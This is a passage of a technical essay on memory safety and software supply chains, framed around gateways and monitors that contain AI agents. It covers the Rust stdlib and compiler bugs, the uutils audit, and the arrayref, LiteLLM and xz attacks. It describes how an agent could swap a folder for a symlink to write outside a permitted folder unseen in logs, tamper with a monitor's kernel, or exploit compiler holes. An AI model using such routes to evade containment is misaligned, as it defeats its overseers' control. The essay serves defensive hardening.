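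*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) describes several more. Bae's team at Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library with Hyenas, the research version of an AI system that scans code for vulnerabilities. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour. Safe Rust prevents this only if the unsafe code in the standard library is sound, and in these cases it was not. Bae groups the causes into three patterns of misplaced trust.

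Unsafe Rust code can corrupt memory if a panic interrupts it halfway through a change. A Rust program panics when it reaches a state it cannot handle, such as an index outside an array. The thread usually then exits the functions it was running and frees their values. Suppose unsafe code copies a value out of a list, passes the copy to a user-supplied function, and plans to put the result back in the same place. During that call, the list and the function each hold a copy of the value, so if the function panics, the cleanup may free the value's memory twice. Unsafe code therefore has to leave the data in a consistent state before it calls anything that might panic.

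Unsafe code can corrupt memory if it trusts a user-supplied implementation to be correct. `collect_bytes` has this fault because it relies on a `len` that someone else wrote. For the same reason, Rust's sorted map has to stay memory-safe even when a user-supplied comparison gives contradictory results.

**Trusting the underlying system.** The standard library calls the operating system to read files, open connections and start threads, and its unsafe code has to make assumptions about the results. For example, a function might request up to 4,096 bytes and treat as valid however many the system reports having delivered. If that number were too high, the function would return memory that had never been written to. Some system behaviour also falls outside Rust's guarantee. On Linux, for example, safe Rust code can overwrite its own process's memory by writing to a special file, a case that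 Rust's documentation explicitly excludes.

RUDRA, also led by Bae, looked for the first two patterns, among others, five years earlier. Bae concludes that these two patterns remain difficult even though programmers know them. Bae also thinks that finding faults at the boundary with the operating system has only recently become practical.

The first two patterns cause memory corruption only if the program contains code that panics at the wrong moment or implements an interface incorrectly. Someone who can only send data to a gateway cannot add such code, and must rely on the gateway's programmers having already written it. Panics are the more worrying of the two, since malformed input often causes them. The third pattern depends on who controls the system underneath. The assumption is a poor one for a monitor that runs inside the agent's own virtual machine, because the monitor may get its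 answers from a kernel that the agent has tampered with.

The size of the Rust standard library helps explain why such faults survive. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) reports roughly 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. The library's developers have long tested it and run it through Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour, but neither method covers everything a caller might do.

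### Faults in the compiler

The guarantee also depends on the compiler rejecting every program that breaks the rules. In a few known cases, the compiler accepts such a program, which can then read freed memory even if its unsafe code is correct.

On October 13, 2026, someone reported a bug in Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces the rules on references. Owen explains in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (2026) that a program could assign a short-lived reference to a field declared to hold only long-lived data. Code that ran during cleanup could then use the reference after the data was gone. The Rust developers consider the bug a high priority but think only deliberately malicious code would exploit it.

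Less than two months later, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) described a search for errors that don't cause an obvious crash. The researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is safe, and treated each place where the proof failed as a possible bug. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that this produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after freeing it, because of a compiler bug more than seven years old.

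Rust's maintainers know that some code can cause undefined behaviour without using `unsafe`. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* sets the goal of fixing every known hole of this kind. A compiler can also translate correct source code into incorrect machine code, as has happened in Wasmtime, a Rust program that runs other programs in a sandbox.

For a gateway that only receives data from an agent, the holes in the borrow checker matter little, because to exploit them the agent would need to write Rust source code and have someone compile it into the gateway. They matter more when an operator lets an AI write part of the software and relies on a ban on `unsafe` to keep that part harmless. Some research operating systems, such as RedLeaf, have used a similar restriction to separate extensions from the kernel. Someone trying to get around the ban could use one of these holes, so it is a poor way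 to confine a model that can find dozens of them.

### C and C++ underneath

When a program written in a memory-safe language calls a C library, the memory-safety guarantee holds only if the C code is free of undefined behaviour and both sides follow the same rules for the data they exchange. For example, a C function may keep a copy of a pointer it received and use it later. This can be correct in C, but if the pointer came from a Rust reference, the Rust compiler may already have optimized the program on the assumption that no other code could change the data.

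*A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich, 2024) looked for this kind of disagreement. Miri was the only tool that could check a running program against Rust's rules on shared pointers, but it could not find bugs in foreign functions. The researchers therefore combined it with an interpreter for the compiled C code and ran Rust libraries' tests through both. They found more than 40 cases of undefined or unwanted behaviour, including one in a library that the Rust developers maintain.

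Python programs have the same exposure, usually on a larger scale, because so much of their numerical work happens in C and C++. The flaw CVE-2025-62164 in vLLM, a widely used server for running language models, shows how a request can reach native code through Python. A client could send a prompt as embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. The server loaded them with PyTorch, a machine-learning library with a Python interface to C++ code.

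PyTorch can store a mostly empty array in sparse form, as a list of values and their positions. To rebuild the full array, native code allocates the space and writes each value at its listed position. The positions need to be checked first, because a list for a four-place array could contain a value for the ninth place. PyTorch has this check, but NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* explains that version 2.8.0 turned it off by default, and vLLM did not check the data itself. A malicious request could therefore cause a write outside the array.

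This could crash the server and might also let an attacker run code on it, even though the Python code broke none of the language's rules. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* listed no known exploitation in late November 2025, and version 0.11.1 of vLLM fixes the flaw. A filter or logger running in the same server process would also be exposed, however carefully its programmers had written it.

### Is unsafe Rust worse than C?

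Vander Stoep cites Android's record to reject what critics of Rust sometimes suggest, that unsafe Rust is more error-prone than C because it has to obey rules about references that C doesn't have. He says that even treating a line of unsafe Rust as being as risky as a line of C would considerably overstate the danger.

The known densities support him, but under the most pessimistic assumptions the advantage almost disappears. Multiplying the statistical upper limit of 5.6 errors by 2.6 to account for undiscovered ones gives about 15 errors in 200,000 unsafe lines, or 73 per million. That is not far below 100 per million, the cautious guess for C and C++. Many unsafe lines probably just call a C function, and an error inside that function would count against C. If half the lines do this, the rest could have about 146 errors per million, more than the guess for C. It seems unlikely that all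 these assumptions hold at once, but one observed error is too little data to rule that out.

Android's programmers also work under better conditions than most. They get extra review, and Google is preparing a training course on writing unsafe code. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone may make more mistakes. A count of vulnerabilities also leaves out undefined behaviour that has caused no harm so far but might do so with the next version of the compiler.

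The case for Rust doesn't depend on unsafe Rust being less faulty than C. If the two were equally faulty, and mistakes in safe code never corrupted memory on their own, a codebase with 4% unsafe code would have about 1/25 as many memory errors as the same amount of C. The proportion of unsafe code matters more here than its quality. That proportion may be far higher than Android's 4% in a virtual machine monitor or a driver than in a policy engine, so the unsafe code in containment software has to be counted rather than estimated from Android's figure.

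### What Miri, fuzzing and small wrappers catch

Miri runs a Rust program one step at a time instead of compiling it to machine code. It tracks which memory the program has allocated, which bytes it has initialized, and which references may currently use them. When the program breaks a rule, Miri stops and reports the place, even if the mistake would have had no visible effect on a real computer. Programs run more slowly under Miri, and it checks only the paths that a test takes. It would find the fault in `collect_bytes` only if a test supplied a sequence with the wrong length, no matter how many tests used ordinary sequences.

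A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. Fioraldi, Holz and Balzarotti describe how Rust programmers use traditional fuzzers to find memory corruption in unsafe blocks, and note that most of these fuzzers are written in memory-unsafe languages. Programmers often combine fuzzing with AddressSanitizer, which makes a program crash immediately when it accesses memory invalidly. Carlini and colleagues found AddressSanitizer so reliable that all 112 bug reports they sent to Firefox's developers were genuine.

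Fuzzing works well for parsers and image decoders, where the danger comes from input data. With the right build settings, it can also test the C libraries underneath, which Miri mostly cannot. But a fuzzer that varies only the bytes in a sequence would never find the fault in `collect_bytes`, because the fault appears only when the function is used with incorrect code. AddressSanitizer also will not report code that breaks a rule about references as long as every access hits valid memory.

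Programmers can also reduce the amount of code that needs such testing. They put each unsafe operation in a small wrapper with a safe interface, document its assumptions, and have someone check that no caller can violate them. They can forbid unsafe code in the rest of the program with a single line, and the compiler then rejects any that is added. A reviewer of a small `collect_bytes` may well ask what guarantees the length, and will probably find that `push` is fast enough.

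Wrappers work when their assumptions depend only on the code inside them. The Binder driver kept its unsafe operation in one place and included a written justification, but it still failed because a different function moved the items out of the list. To prevent this, the list's interface would have to make such a move impossible, or reviewers would have to reread the justification whenever someone changes code that uses the list.

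These risks are manageable for the gateway between an agent and a company's files. Its two hundred lines need no unsafe code, so its programmers can forbid it there. Unsafe code remains in the parser, the logging library and the standard library, along with any C they call. The programmers can fuzz the whole gateway with malformed requests, since the agent controls the requests, and run the tests of its Rust libraries under Miri.

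## Which errors does a memory-safe language let through?

A memory-safe language lets through errors in which a program handles its own memory correctly but mishandles something else, such as a file, another process or a user's permissions. In 2026, an audit of the Rust versions of Ubuntu's basic command-line tools found 113 issues. Of these, 44 received a CVE, and none of the 44 was a classic memory error.

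### The audit of uutils

Shell scripts on Linux rely on small programs such as `cp`, which copies files, and `chmod`, which changes their permissions. On most systems these come from GNU coreutils, a collection written in C. The uutils project is rewriting the collection in Rust. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made the rewrite the default in Ubuntu 25.10.

Canonical's *An update on rust-coreutils* explains that an internal review raised serious concerns, so the company paid the security firm Zellic for an independent audit. In the first round, from December 2025 to January 2026, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive tools and found 73 issues. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes the severities as 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low. In the second round, in February and March, Zellic examined the remaining tools and found 40 more issues. Zellic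 also wrote some of the fixes.

Ubuntu 26.04, a long-term support release, uses the Rust versions of most coreutils but kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because the Rust ones still had check-then-use races. Johnsson (2026), in *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider*, lists two more tools still on GNU in May, `true` and `df`, with `df` held back by a separate bug. Holwerda (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, reports that the uutils developers had resolved the races by September. Canonical's release announcement (2026) confirms that Ubuntu 26.10, released on October 15, completes the move to Rust.

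Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reproduces the descriptions of all 44 CVEs. Sorted by their main cause, they look like this:

| Main cause | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Something can change between two steps, or protection comes a step too late | 13 |
| The program ignores or loses an error | 5 |
| The program assumes that all text is valid UTF-8, the usual encoding | 5 |
| The program compares paths by their spelling | 3 |
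| The program looks something up after entering an untrusted directory | 1 |
| The program differs from the GNU tool in some other way | 17 |

A few of the 44 CVEs could go in two rows, and the last row is a mixture. The CVEs also differ greatly in importance. One of the minor ones covers a calculator tool that reports a division by zero in a part of an expression it should have skipped. uutils' *Security Policy* treats wrong output as an ordinary bug unless it affects privileges or safety, and by that standard some of the 44 barely count as vulnerabilities.

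### A race between deleting and creating

The `install` tool copies a program into place, often with administrator rights. The uutils version deleted any old file at the destination and then created a new one with the same name. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* shows that between these two steps, anyone who could write to that directory could put a symbolic link at the destination, which is a file that redirects to another path. The second step followed the link, so `install` could overwrite a system file that this user had no right to change.

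The operating system looks up a path again on every call, so both steps can use the same path in the source code and still reach different files. The borrow checker can guarantee that no other part of the program changes the variable that holds the path, but it cannot prevent changes on the disk.

The `create_new` option fixes this by making the second step fail if anything, even a link, already has that name. The operating system then checks the name and creates the file in one indivisible operation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35355* (2026) also recommends creating the file atomically.

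A related mistake is to set permissions too late. When a user asked `mkdir` for a private directory, the uutils version created an ordinary one and restricted it afterwards. The `cp` tool did the same with files. Because the operating system checks permissions when a program opens a file, another user who opens the file in the brief moment before its permissions change can keep reading it afterwards. The fix is to set the permissions in the call that creates the file.

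Fixes for such errors in the source code did not immediately reach users. Canonical wrote that the uutils developers had resolved the vast majority of the issues, but Funk found three of the CVEs still present in a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04. One was a race condition in `mkfifo`, which created a channel between processes and set its permissions in a separate step. Funk contributes to the GNU tools and concedes that he may overestimate the practical impact.

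### The same race in the gateway

Suppose that the gateway between an agent and a company's files overwrites existing reports with this function:

```rust
fn save(path: &Path, text: &[u8]) -> io::Result<()> {
    let real = fs::canonicalize(path)?;
    if !real.starts_with("/work/reports") {
        return Err(io::ErrorKind::PermissionDenied.into());
    }
    fs::write(&real, text)
}
```

The check is better than the one that let `/work/reports/../payroll` through. The function `canonicalize` asks the operating system where the path really leads, following all dots and links, and `starts_with` compares whole folder names. Even so, the write can land in the wrong place:

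1. The agent asks to write `/work/reports/q3/summary.txt`. The gateway resolves the path and finds that it lies in the permitted folder.
2. The folder `q3` disappears, and a symbolic link with the same name takes its place. It points to `/work/payroll`.
3. The gateway calls `fs::write`. The operating system follows the path again, goes through the link, and overwrites `summary.txt` in the payroll folder if such a file exists, or creates it if not.

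The gateway's log will say that the agent wrote to `/work/reports/q3`, so a person who reads it later will see nothing unusual.

An agent that can access files only through this function can't make the swap, because the function doesn't create links. But many agents can also run commands in a sandbox, and operators often share the working folder with that sandbox. The agent can then create the link to `/work/payroll` from inside the sandbox, where that path doesn't exist, and the gateway will follow it outside the sandbox, where the path does exist. The window between check and write may last only microseconds, but an agent can repeat the request thousands of times.

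The gateway can close the window by working with file handles instead of paths. A handle, which Unix calls a file descriptor, is a number that stands for a file or folder the program has already opened. It stays attached to that same file or folder even if someone renames it or puts something else in its place. The gateway opens `/work/reports` once, when it starts, and keeps the handle as `reports`. For each request it then opens one part of the path at a time:

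```rust
let q3 = openat(&reports, "q3",
    OFlags::DIRECTORY | OFlags::NOFOLLOW, Mode::empty())?;
let file = openat(&q3, "summary.txt",
    OFlags::WRONLY | OFlags::TRUNC | OFlags::NOFOLLOW, Mode::empty())?;
File::from(file).write_all(text)
```

Each `openat` call looks for a name inside a folder that is already open, and `NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if the name belongs to a link. If the agent replaces `q3` with a link before the first call, the gateway refuses the request. If the agent replaces it afterwards, the handle still refers to the original folder, so the text goes there and not to the payroll folder.

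GitLab recommends this same method for a similar race in `install`. `NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last part of a path, so the gateway has to split the path and open each part separately. It must also refuse the name `..`, which would lead out of the folder. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, would still get through, but an agent that sees only the shared folder cannot make one to a file outside it.

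### Comparing paths by their spelling

The `chmod` tool can change the permissions of everything below a folder. Doing this to the root folder `/`, which contains the entire system, can make a computer unusable, so the `--preserve-root` option forbids it. In uutils, the option checked only whether the user had typed exactly `/`, so any other path to the root folder, including a symbolic link, passed the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35338* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.3 out of 10.

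The uutils version of `rm`, which deletes files, had a similar flaw. It correctly refused to delete the current folder when the user wrote `.`, but accepted `./`, which means the same thing. It then deleted the folder's contents while displaying the message "Invalid input".

The uutils developers fixed `chmod` by resolving the path before comparing it. In a Hacker News discussion of corrode's article, Funk prefers GNU's method, which compares device and inode numbers. On a Unix system, each file's inode number is unique on its device, so two paths lead to the same file exactly when both numbers match, however the paths are written. Resolving whole paths can also be slow. In an extremely deep folder that Funk built as a test, GNU's `cp` copied a small file in a hundredth of a second, while the uutils version took almost 13 seconds.

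Corrode considers either method safe for the root folder, because the root has no parent folder in which someone could swap it. For any other folder, a program that resolves the path, compares it and then uses the folder by name has the same race as the gateway. Comparing the device and inode numbers of files that are already open avoids both problems.

### Losing an error on the way

When `chmod` processes several files, it should report failure if it fails on any of them. The uutils version stored each file's result in the same variable, overwriting the previous result. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uu_chmod package* (2026) says the tool therefore reported success whenever the last file succeeded. A script that restricts access to a folder of passwords might fail on half of the files and continue as if it had protected them all.

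Rust does more than most languages to prevent this kind of mistake. A function that can fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the compiler warns if the caller ignores it. But `chmod` used each result before overwriting it, so the compiler gave no warning. The copying tool `dd` converted an error into an empty value with `.ok()`, which also avoids the warning. Its programmers wanted to match GNU's handling of special files such as `/dev/null`, where that error is harmless. But the same line also ran for ordinary files, so if the disk was full, `dd` could leave a damaged backup and still report success.

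If a file with the requested name already existed, `mkfifo` printed a message saying so but still changed the existing file's permissions. This could make a private key readable to other users. According to GitLab, the recommended fix is a single `continue` statement after the message, so that the program moves on to the next name.

### Doing something other than the original

On Unix, `kill` sends a signal to a process, usually to make it stop. The GNU version interprets `kill -1` as "send signal number 1" and reports an error because the user has not named a process. The uutils version treated −1 as a process number and sent the default signal to it. On Linux, process −1 means every process the user is allowed to signal, so a half-typed command could end all of them.

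This code is safe in Rust's sense, and a programmer who had never used the GNU tool might find either reading reasonable. Only someone who knows the behavior existing scripts depend on could spot the mistake. The same is true of a mistake in the uutils version of `tr`, a tool that replaces or deletes characters. It treated the space as a visible character, so a script meant to delete visible characters but keep spaces deleted both.

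The uutils developers now run GNU's own tests against their tools, which corrode considers the right defence against this type of error. The tests do find differences. heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0* reports that 56 failed with that version, up from 21, mainly because GNU had added new tests. But the tests cover only the behaviour that GNU's developers thought to test. Most software that controls an AI system has no older version to compare it with, so its developers have to write down the expected behaviour themselves.

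### Looking up a name in the wrong place

In corrode's view, the worst flaw the audit found was in `chroot`. This tool starts a program that treats a chosen folder as the whole file system. An administrator can also choose which user account the program runs under. The uutils version looked up that account after entering the folder, while it still had full administrator rights.

On most Linux systems, the lookup loads a library that locates user accounts. Once `chroot` has entered the folder, the system searches for that library inside it. Anyone who could write to the folder could supply their own library, and `chroot` would run its code with administrator rights. The GNU version looks up the user before entering the folder, and the uutils developers fixed theirs by doing the same.

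The compiler accepts either order, because both are valid sequences of function calls. To see that the order matters, a reviewer has to know that this lookup loads code, which the function's name doesn't suggest. The same error can occur in any privileged tool that enters an AI agent's workspace to prepare it and then loads a library or settings file that the agent could have changed.

### When data runs as code

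Injection flaws have caused some of the most serious incidents in memory-safe languages, but the audit offers few examples because the uutils tools are local programs without a network service. In an injection flaw, a program inserts outside text into a command, and the receiving system treats part of that text as instructions. In the classic case, a program builds a database query by pasting in a user's name. If the name contains characters with a special meaning in the query language, it can change what the query does. The standard fix is to send the query and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as part of the query.

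The best-known incident of this type in Java is Log4Shell, from December 2021. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, searched log messages for certain expressions and evaluated them. One kind of expression fetched an object from a server named in the message, and the library could then load and run code from that server. Anyone who could get text into the log, for example by entering it as a user name, might be able to take over the machine. The developers fixed this by no longer evaluating expressions in messages and by disabling remote lookups by default.

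The incident did not violate Java's memory safety, because loading code from a server is a normal feature of the language. It is worrying for anyone who monitors AI systems, since a monitor's log consists largely of text the AI wrote.

Python has a similar danger in deserialization, which means turning a series of bytes back into the objects of a running program. Data in pickle, Python's built-in format for this, contains instructions for rebuilding each object, which may include calls to almost any function. Loading a pickle from a stranger therefore amounts to running the stranger's program, and Python's documentation warns against it.

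In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a group of such flaws under the name ShadowMQ. The servers that run language models often divide work among several processes, which exchange Python objects over a network connection. Oligo first found that Meta's Llama Stack loaded these messages with pickle without checking who sent them. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that can express only data such as numbers, text and lists. Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other projects, partly because developers had copied it from one another. Anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

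In vLLM, this could give an attacker the same control as the out-of-bounds write through PyTorch, without any invalid memory access. Python and Java are arguably worse choices than C for this class of error, because C's standard library has nothing comparable to pickle. Rust programmers usually load data with a library that only fills in types they have declared beforehand, so a message can't choose a function to call.

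### The memory errors that GNU had

The rewrite may still have been a good idea. According to corrode, GNU's release notes from 2021 to 2026 include a long series of memory errors, while the Rust tools had none in a comparable period. The article lists nine of the GNU errors, including a buffer overflow in `pwd`, which only prints the name of the current folder, and one in `split` that received its own CVE in 2024. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1195* adds a read beyond the end of a buffer in `uniq`.

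Funk disputes this and points to an older advisory. OSV's *GHSA-w9vv-q986-vj7x* (2021) describes a flaw in the uutils version of `od`, a tool that displays the raw bytes of a file. Before version 0.0.4, its code could expose uninitialized memory, which still contains whatever was stored there earlier. A Hacker News commenter objected that the developers had fixed the flaw long before Ubuntu adopted the tools. Another replied that corrode's list for GNU also goes back to 2021, so an advisory from that year belongs in the comparison.

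Funk is right that the number isn't zero, but the flaw in `od` is the same kind as the one in `collect_bytes`. The `od` code passed an uninitialized buffer to a reading function that the caller could supply. This was safe only if the function wrote to the buffer without reading from it. As Positive Technologies' *PT-2021-18547* explains, a function written in safe Rust could also read from it. The developers fixed this by filling the buffer with zeros first. Running `od` on a file was probably never dangerous, because the standard function for reading files doesn't read the buffer's old contents.

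Nine or more memory errors against one is still a clear difference, though it's not a measurement of the two languages. GNU's tools have far more users who might notice an error, and corrode acknowledges that the audit may have missed memory errors in the Rust code. On the other hand, the GNU tools are about 40 years old, so most of their errors should have been fixed by now.

For these tools, the errors that Rust let through seem worse than those it prevented. Several of the GNU errors involve reading or writing a single byte too many, in tools that people mostly run on their own files, while the flaw in `chroot` could give away administrator rights. Memory errors made up most of the critical vulnerabilities in Android, but its media and radio code handles complicated data from strangers. Tools such as `install` and `chmod`, like the gateway, handle simple data and have a lot of power over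 files.

The audit also shows how a rewrite can lose knowledge contained in the old code. Commenters on Hacker News called most of the mistakes elementary and wrote that the developers of GNU and other Unix systems had dealt with them decades ago. The old C code contained the solutions, often without an explanation, and the developers who rewrote it had to discover the problems again.

### Does Rust make races easier to write?

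Funk, who says his experience with Rust is limited, finds that its file functions make check-then-use races far too easy to write, and corrode partly agrees. The functions Rust programmers find first, such as `File::create` and `fs::remove_file`, all take a path. C programmers on Unix more naturally use `openat` and its relatives, which take a handle, and most C functions that create files take the permissions in the same call. Rust programmers can use these functions too, but only through additional libraries or unsafe code.

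One Hacker News commenter defended Rust by pointing out that its file functions correspond almost exactly to Unix system calls, many of which are just as prone to races. Renaming a file in Unix, for instance, requires two paths, and the file can't be specified by its handle. Another replied that the comparison isn't quite fair because Rust's standard library left out the entire `openat` family. A third said that nearly every language has this gap and mentioned Go as an early disappointment. Go narrowed the gap in February 2025 by adding `os.Root`, which keeps all file operations inside a chosen folder even if someone swaps in a link.

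The criticism seems justified, but it concerns a library, which a project can replace, rather than the language. A commenter suggested that uutils should wrap all file access in its own handle-based functions and have an automatic check reject the standard functions everywhere else. The developers have taken steps toward this. Version 0.9.0 introduced a `safe_copy` module that protects copying against races. An earlier module for walking safely through folders had its own CVE because the developers had enabled it only on Linux, leaving the tools unprotected on macOS and FreeBSD.

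### What stricter types could have caught

Programmers can extend what the compiler checks by expressing their own rules as types. One of the CVEs concerned `id`, which displays information about a user. The tool needed the name that belongs to a user number, but its code passed a group number to the lookup. On Linux both are plain 32-bit numbers, so the compiler had no objection. Two short definitions would have changed that:

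```rust
struct UserId(u32);
struct GroupId(u32);

fn user_name(id: UserId) -> Option<String> { /* ... */ }
```

Passing a `GroupId` to `user_name` now causes a compile-time error. uutils has since switched to a library with more specific types for many operating system calls, and heise online lists `id` among the tools that use it.

The same idea works for checks. The gateway's programmers could define a type `ReportFile` that contains an open handle, and write only one function that produces it, which opens each part of the path safely. If the function that writes text accepts only a `ReportFile`, nobody can forget the check, because code that passes an ordinary path doesn't compile. A type called `CheckedPath` that contains a path would be much less useful, because the folder could change after the path was checked. As corrode puts it, a type system cannot encode the time that passes between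 two calls to the operating system.

With types of this sort, the compiler could have caught quite a few of the uutils errors:

- A handle type would prevent the races, provided that the function creating a file also requires its permissions. It would have caught the error in `mkfifo` too, because a failed creation produces no handle to pass to the next step.
- A type for file identity, containing the device and inode numbers, would prevent comparisons by spelling.
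- If the function that enters the new root folder required a user that the program had already looked up, the faulty order in `chroot` would not compile. Other lookups after that point could still go wrong.

Together with two errors in `id`, these make up at most 20 of the 44 CVEs. Twenty is a generous estimate because it assumes the programmers had thought of each rule before they made the mistake. Someone who knows that a lookup after `chroot` is dangerous will probably put the lines in the right order anyway. The types are more useful to the next programmer, who may not know about the danger.

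A strict type can also cause errors. Rust's ordinary text type, `String`, accepts only valid UTF-8, but Unix allows almost any bytes in file names and settings. Because programmers used `String` for such data, `comm`, which compares files, replaced invalid bytes with a placeholder and corrupted its output, and `sort` panicked. `printenv`, which lists the settings that a process has received, left out any entry containing invalid bytes, so an administrator looking for a malicious setting might not see it. Rust has another type, `OsString`, for this kind of data. A monitor that records an agent's commands also needs to preserve invalid bytes, because otherwise the agent can make an entry disappear by adding one.

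Types would have done little to prevent the remaining differences from GNU. A programmer could define separate types for signals and processes, but the code that reads `kill -1` would still have to decide which one the user meant. In the gateway, `ReportFile` guarantees that every write goes to the folder the gateway opened at startup. If the operator set that folder to `/work` instead of `/work/reports`, the program still compiles and every check succeeds, but the agent can write to the payroll folder even without a race.

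## Does a memory-safe language protect against a compromised dependency?

A memory-safe language does not protect against a compromised dependency, because a malicious library does not need to corrupt memory. It can read files and open network connections with ordinary function calls, and the operating system gives it the same permissions as the program that contains it. In the gateway between an agent and a company's files, a compromised request-parsing library could bypass the path check and write to the reports folder. The `ReportFile` type would not prevent this, since the library could call the standard file functions directly.

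A dependency is any library that a program needs, including the libraries that its libraries need. Mozilla's *Motivation*, which introduces a tool for reviewing Rust libraries, describes technical barriers between a program's components as ideal but often unrealistic today. Without such barriers, one bad library among hundreds can compromise the whole program.

### Code that runs before the program exists

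Rust's package manager, Cargo, downloads library packages, called crates, from a public registry, crates.io. A crate can include a build script, a program that Cargo runs before it compiles the crate, for example to find a C library on the computer. A crate can also provide procedural macros, which run inside the compiler and generate code.

Both have full access to the developer's machine. In *No one owes you supply chain security*, purplesyringa points out that opening a project in an editor can be enough to run them, because a common editor tool starts checking the code immediately. The gateway's server may be well protected, but a developer's laptop often holds the keys to that server and the passwords for publishing new releases.

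jsbarretto (2026), in *Cargo security wishlist*, proposes confining build scripts and macros to a sandbox unless the developer explicitly trusts a crate. But according to one participant in the forum thread *Build Security*, Rust's security team does not want to treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. Go's designers avoided much of the problem, since Go's tools run no code from a library while downloading or building it. The library's code still runs as soon as someone starts or tests the program.

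### The attack on arrayref

On August 20, 2026, an attacker used a build script to attack users of arrayref, a small crate for working with fixed-size pieces of arrays. Many developers use arrayref without having chosen it, because other popular crates depend on it. McCarthy and Read (2026) estimate in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* that three-quarters of environments with any Rust software contain it.

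The attacker had probably taken over the computer or credentials of arrayref's author. That morning, a new account called `dtolney` published a crate named `proc-macro1`. Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack* identifies the name as an imitation of `proc-macro2`, a genuine and widely used crate. The build script in `proc-macro1` downloaded malware and ran it.

The attacker then used the author's account to publish a version of arrayref that depended on `proc-macro1`. Arrayref had had no dependencies in its ten-year history. The attacker also yanked the most recent genuine versions, so Cargo would not choose them for new projects.

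Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, gives the Rust security team's account. At 7:15 UTC, the team received a report that `proc-macro1` was malicious, thanks to researchers at the security company Nextron Systems. The malicious arrayref appeared in that same minute. The team confirmed the report and then discovered that arrayref and two other crates by its author were also affected:

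| Crate | Published (UTC) | Deleted (UTC) | Minutes online |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrayref 0.3.10 | 07:15 | 08:41 | 86 |
| internment 0.8.7 | 07:34 | 09:04 | 90 |
| append-only-vec 0.1.9 | 07:37 | 09:25 | 107 |

The attacker published the last two after the report arrived. The team deleted all three versions, along with `proc-macro1` and five similar crates. It also restored the yanked versions and locked the author's account as a precaution.

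Users downloaded the malicious version of arrayref 2,285 times, less than 10% of all arrayref downloads. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) attributes the low share to lock files. A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, and Cargo keeps using those versions until someone asks for an update. Most users' lock files listed an older version of arrayref.

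McCarthy and Read found that the attacker's servers overlapped with those of recent North Korean campaigns. In September, *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) warned of a continuing campaign against the owners of popular crates. Strangers arrange a video call about a job or a project, then persuade the target to install something or run a command. The Rust team has not explained how the attacker got into the arrayref author's account, so any connection to this campaign is a guess.

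Rust's memory safety did not affect the attack, because a build script that downloads and runs a file can be written entirely in safe Rust. Cargo's design contributed because it runs such scripts automatically, so developers only had to compile their own project to trigger the attack.

### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python gateway that passes requests from applications to language models. Because it connects to many providers, it often holds a company's keys to all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

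The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner written in Go that they had already compromised. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically on their code and had not fixed which version to use. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could read those credentials. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, Python's package registry, without changing the source code on GitHub.

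The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's own. One version also included a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, which put programs at risk even if they did not use LiteLLM. People noticed the malware quickly because it had a bug. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, it kept starting new processes until the machine crashed.

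LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure to the malicious versions at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 60,000 to 80,000 times in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI estimates that these were 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations during the attack, compared with less than 10% for arrayref. The most likely reason is that Cargo creates a lock file by default, whereas Python's standard installer fetches the latest version unless someone specifies another. The comparison is rough because the two registries may have counted over different periods. The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its developers had pinned the dependencies to exact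 versions.

Go and Python both prevent most memory errors, but that did not prevent the exposure in this case. A gateway written in Rust with the same build process would have exposed the same publishing credentials.

### The xz backdoor

The xz backdoor of 2024 did not rely on a memory error either, although xz is a compression library written in C. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping its maintainer and had gained the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor, hidden in what looked like test data. A build step that was in the release archives but not in the public source code added it to the library.

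On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loaded xz indirectly. Anyone with a certain secret key could have run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March because logins were taking half a second too long. The first malicious version had been out for about five weeks, but most stable Linux releases had not yet adopted the new versions.

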